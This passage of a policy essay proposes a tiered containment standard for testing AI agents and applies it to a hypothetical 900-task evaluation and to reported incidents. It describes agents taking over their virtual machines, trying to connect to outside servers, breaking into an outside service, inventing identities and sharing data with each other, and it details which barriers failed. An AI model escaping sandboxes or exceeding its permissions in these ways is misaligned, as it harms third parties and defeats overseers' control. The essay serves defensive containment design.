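| Safeguards | All on | Filters and monitors off | Safety training also missing |
| Runs in the whole evaluation | Up to 100, each up to 1 hour | Up to 1,000, each up to 24 hours | More or longer runs, or agents that can contact each other |
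| Outbound access | None | None | Any live connection, direct or through a service |
| Barriers | Sealed sandbox; software copied in beforehand; separate login and storage for each run | A virtual machine; a second network barrier with its own administrators and credentials | Machines and services that no other work uses; live connections only to listed destinations; no messages to anyone who has not agreed |
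| Checks before the test | Try every known path out; confirm that alerts reach a person; state the scope in the prompt | A second team repeats the checks with its own tools; each task has a worked solution, or moves to Tier 3 | People and models try to break out; a small pilot; unsolved tasks in a separate batch |
| Monitoring | Automated monitor; logs that agents cannot change; search of all transcripts afterwards | Someone on call at all hours | Someone watching throughout; risky actions wait for a person's approval |
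| Stop rule | Pause a run that raises an alarm; if the alarm is real, stop every run that shares a service with it | Pause those other runs too if nobody clears the alarm within 30 minutes | Someone outside the organisation approves any restart |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | First report in 72 hours, causes in 30 days | Same as Tier 1 | Short notice within 24 hours as well |
| Inspection | Tester registers the environment; random visits | Yearly outside inspection; continuous access to the results of checks | Inspector approves the environment before the first run and can stop the test |

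Whatever the tier, the tester should warn affected outsiders as soon as it can identify them.

The WHO gave up fixed laboratory levels partly because they were too strict for some work, and a tier table could recreate that problem. The draft reduces the problem by allowing a well-understood model to be in Tier 2 for a short sealed test and in Tier 3 for a test with internet access. It also sets its requirements as minimums, so a tester who sees an unusual hazard must add safeguards against it, as a laboratory does after a risk assessment.

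### A test with 900 tasks

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well an unreleased model can exploit software flaws. The developer has 900 tasks and plans to run each one five times, for a total of 4,500 runs. 500 agents will work at a time, each for up to 24 hours. The model's filters and monitors are off, but it still has its safety training. The agents will need software packages, which the developer's existing package service fetches from the internet. The developer's previous model could complete expert-level tasks.

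The test needs at least Tier 2 because its filters and monitors are off. The untested model, the 4,500 runs and the live package service each put it in Tier 3. The developer can remove the live connection by replacing the package service, but the other two factors still keep the test in Tier 3.

To replace it, the developer asks each task's author for a worked solution, which also shows what software the task requires. The developer copies in those packages and a wide range of common tools, and gives every run its own copy. An agent can request other packages, which a person checks and copies in. If agents make one request in every 50 runs, staff will handle 90 requests. At ten minutes each, that is 15 hours of work.

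If many more agents ask, the developer should pause and enlarge the library. OpenAI found that during training, its models probed their surroundings particularly often when tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working. A library that is too small could therefore lead agents to probe more.

Suppose staff run the worked solutions in the finished environment and 700 succeed. Another 50 fail because of a missing file, which staff restore. The remaining 150 tasks have no known solution. The developer wants to keep them because they could reveal an ability that no earlier model had. It schedules them last, with a lower token limit, and tells agents that they will get credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

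Each agent works inside its own virtual machine, on computers that the company uses for nothing else. To test this design, the security team assumes that an agent has taken control of its virtual machine and asks what would still keep the agent off the internet. The team finds a network barrier, but the same cloud administrator account controls both the barrier and the virtual machines. The company moves the barrier to a separate account with different administrators before continuing.

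Staff then try every path on their map of the environment, including one they have opened on purpose to see whether the check detects it. An outside security firm repeats the exercise with its own tools. Next, human specialists, the previous model and the new model try to break out of a copy of the environment connected to nothing else. The American agencies likewise advise using AI for such attacks only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. If the new model takes over its virtual machine, the company has to fix the flaw and restart the checks, even if that delays the test by a week.

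An inspector reviews the map, the check results and the list of people who can change settings, then picks a few paths to test personally. One named executive accepts responsibility for the evaluation. Either the inspector or the executive can refuse to let it start.

The company begins with a pilot of 20 runs. Even if all 20 are clean, as many as 14% of runs could still go wrong, so the pilot is weak evidence about the model and more useful as a rehearsal for the staff. A colleague plants a harmless forbidden action without warning the people on duty, then times how long they take to notice it and stop every run.

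The full test lasts nine days if every agent uses its whole 24 hours. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 45 false alarms, or five a day. Staff would spend about 23 hours clearing them, at 30 minutes each. Only the flagged run pauses during that half hour, so false alarms barely slow the test.

Suppose that on the last day, an agent working on an unsolved task takes control of its virtual machine and tries to connect to an outside server. The network barrier blocks the connection and the monitor raises an alarm. Nobody outside has been harmed, but one barrier has failed, so the company stops every run that shares a service with the agent's run and notifies the regulator within 24 hours. It cannot restart any of these runs until someone outside the company approves the repair.

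The company might reasonably decide not to restart, since it already has results for the 750 tasks with known solutions. When it publishes them, it should state that the agents had no live internet access and that an attacker with the same model might do better.

### The summer's incidents under the draft

OpenAI's July test resembled the invented one and would also have been in Tier 3. Copying packages in beforehand would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the package service was the agents' main way out. If OpenAI had skipped that requirement, the stop rule would still have required a pause after the alert on 27 June.

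The draft standard might still have failed to contain those agents. Two of them took over the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes, which would have left only the network barrier. The escape attempts before the test might reveal an unknown flaw in that barrier, but OpenAI's agents found several new flaws only after weeks of work.

Anthropic intended its affected tests to be offline. They would have been in Tier 2 or Tier 3, depending on the model and the length of the runs. But every tier requires the connection check, which would very likely have exposed the mistake.

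The draft is weaker against environments that a tester forgets to check. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of tests that had been online. A register of environments helps only if it is complete, and a company can't register a test it doesn't know about. The search of transcripts after every evaluation would miss such a test too. An inspector could compare the register with the company's spending on computing, which should show tests that nobody listed.

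AISI's test would have passed an isolation check because AISI had opened the connection deliberately. The ban on messaging people who have not agreed to take part is the requirement most likely to have stopped its agents.

That requirement is also hard to enforce. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and GitHub hosts many tools as well as the public projects that the agents targeted. A filter would have to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking agents from posting anything there. Frontier Security failed to restrict GitHub tightly enough when it tested Kimi K3. If AISI's filter had also failed, the person watching would have been the last protection, and should have had a good chance of noticing an agent that was inventing identities. Copying the tools into the test environment would have been safer, but somewhat less realistic.

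Johnson also includes Google among the companies whose models hacked real organisations over the summer, but does not say which barriers failed, so it is unclear whether the draft standard would have helped.

### Cost to small evaluators

A standard like this could shut out the small organisations that provide much of the independent testing. Watching the agents is not the main problem, because constant watching would add about 14% to the cost of the runs in the invented test. Two people on duty around the clock for nine days would work 54 eight-hour shifts, which would cost $54,000 at an assumed $1,000 a shift. The 4,500 runs would cost about $380,000 at $85 each, the price of a full attempt at AISI's simulated company network.

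The fixed costs are harder to bear, because separate machines, a second network barrier, an escape test and an inspection cost nearly as much for 50 runs as for 4,500. A university group that tests a published model would often be in Tier 2, because anyone can run such a model without the developer's monitors. According to Johnson, critics already think that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. If the standard made some of them stop testing, developers would have even fewer outside evaluators to choose from.

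Shared facilities would solve much of this. Few universities have a BSL-4 laboratory, and scientists who need one usually work at another institution's. Similarly, a government or an industry body could build a Tier 3 environment, have it inspected once for all its users, and rent it out by the day. AISI's free sandboxing software could reduce the cost of the lower tiers.

A shared facility also exposes its users to the same faults, as Irregular's environment did, and a fault in a popular one could affect many more developers. A popular facility would therefore need a more thorough inspection than any of its users could afford alone. Large developers should pay most of the cost, since their models create the hazard.

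### Box-ticking

Testers will look for ways to stay in a less demanding column of the table. They could describe 1,800 runs as two evaluations of 900, or end each run after 23 hours and let a new agent continue from its notes. Inspectors would have to treat the first as one evaluation and the second as one long run. More detailed definitions would not remove the problem, because any cut-off gives testers a reason to stay just under it.

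Testers can also complete a form without doing the work properly. Dugway had a certificate for every batch of anthrax it declared dead. The draft therefore relies where it can on results that are hard to produce through paperwork alone, such as whether a check found a path that somebody had opened on purpose, or how many minutes staff took to stop every run in an unannounced drill. Staff might still learn to expect the drills, so an inspector should choose the time and the forbidden action, and should sometimes check something that is not in the table.

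Some boxes are worth ticking, however, and the connection check that Anthropic's tests lacked is one of them.

### Training runs and internal use

A more serious gap is that the draft covers only evaluations. OpenAI's agents started their message board during a training run. OpenAI later found that improvised communication between agents had become more serious during one training run, with a sharp rise in cases such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to. Even perfect containment during evaluations would not have prevented this. AISI also now warns that risks are emerging earlier, while developers are still building a model.

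The American practices already apply to both training and evaluation, and a containment standard should too. Whenever a model in training can run commands, the developer could treat the training run as a test and assign it a tier. Most large training runs would be in Tier 3, because the model changes constantly and works on a huge number of tasks.

Some Tier 3 requirements would need to change for training runs. Nobody could watch every agent, so people would have to read random samples and whatever the automated monitors flagged. An inspector could approve the training environment once, and again after each significant change. Stopping a training run would cost far more than stopping an evaluation, so it is important to agree on the conditions for stopping in advance. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for this, with responses ranging from immediate containment to changes before the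 next run.

Training also needs a rule with no equivalent in an evaluation. If an agent earns a reward by bypassing a barrier, the developer should remove that reward and check whether the model has learned to bypass barriers. Otherwise, the developer might repair the barrier and still have a model that has learned to look for other ways out.

The draft is less suited to a company's internal use of AI. The company's coding agents work on its real software, often with real credentials, and would be useless in a sealed sandbox. The requirements for separate credentials, logs that agents cannot change and human approval of risky actions could apply to them with little change. But internal use needs its own standard, with more emphasis on what each agent has permission to do, because these agents could not work under the ban on outbound access.
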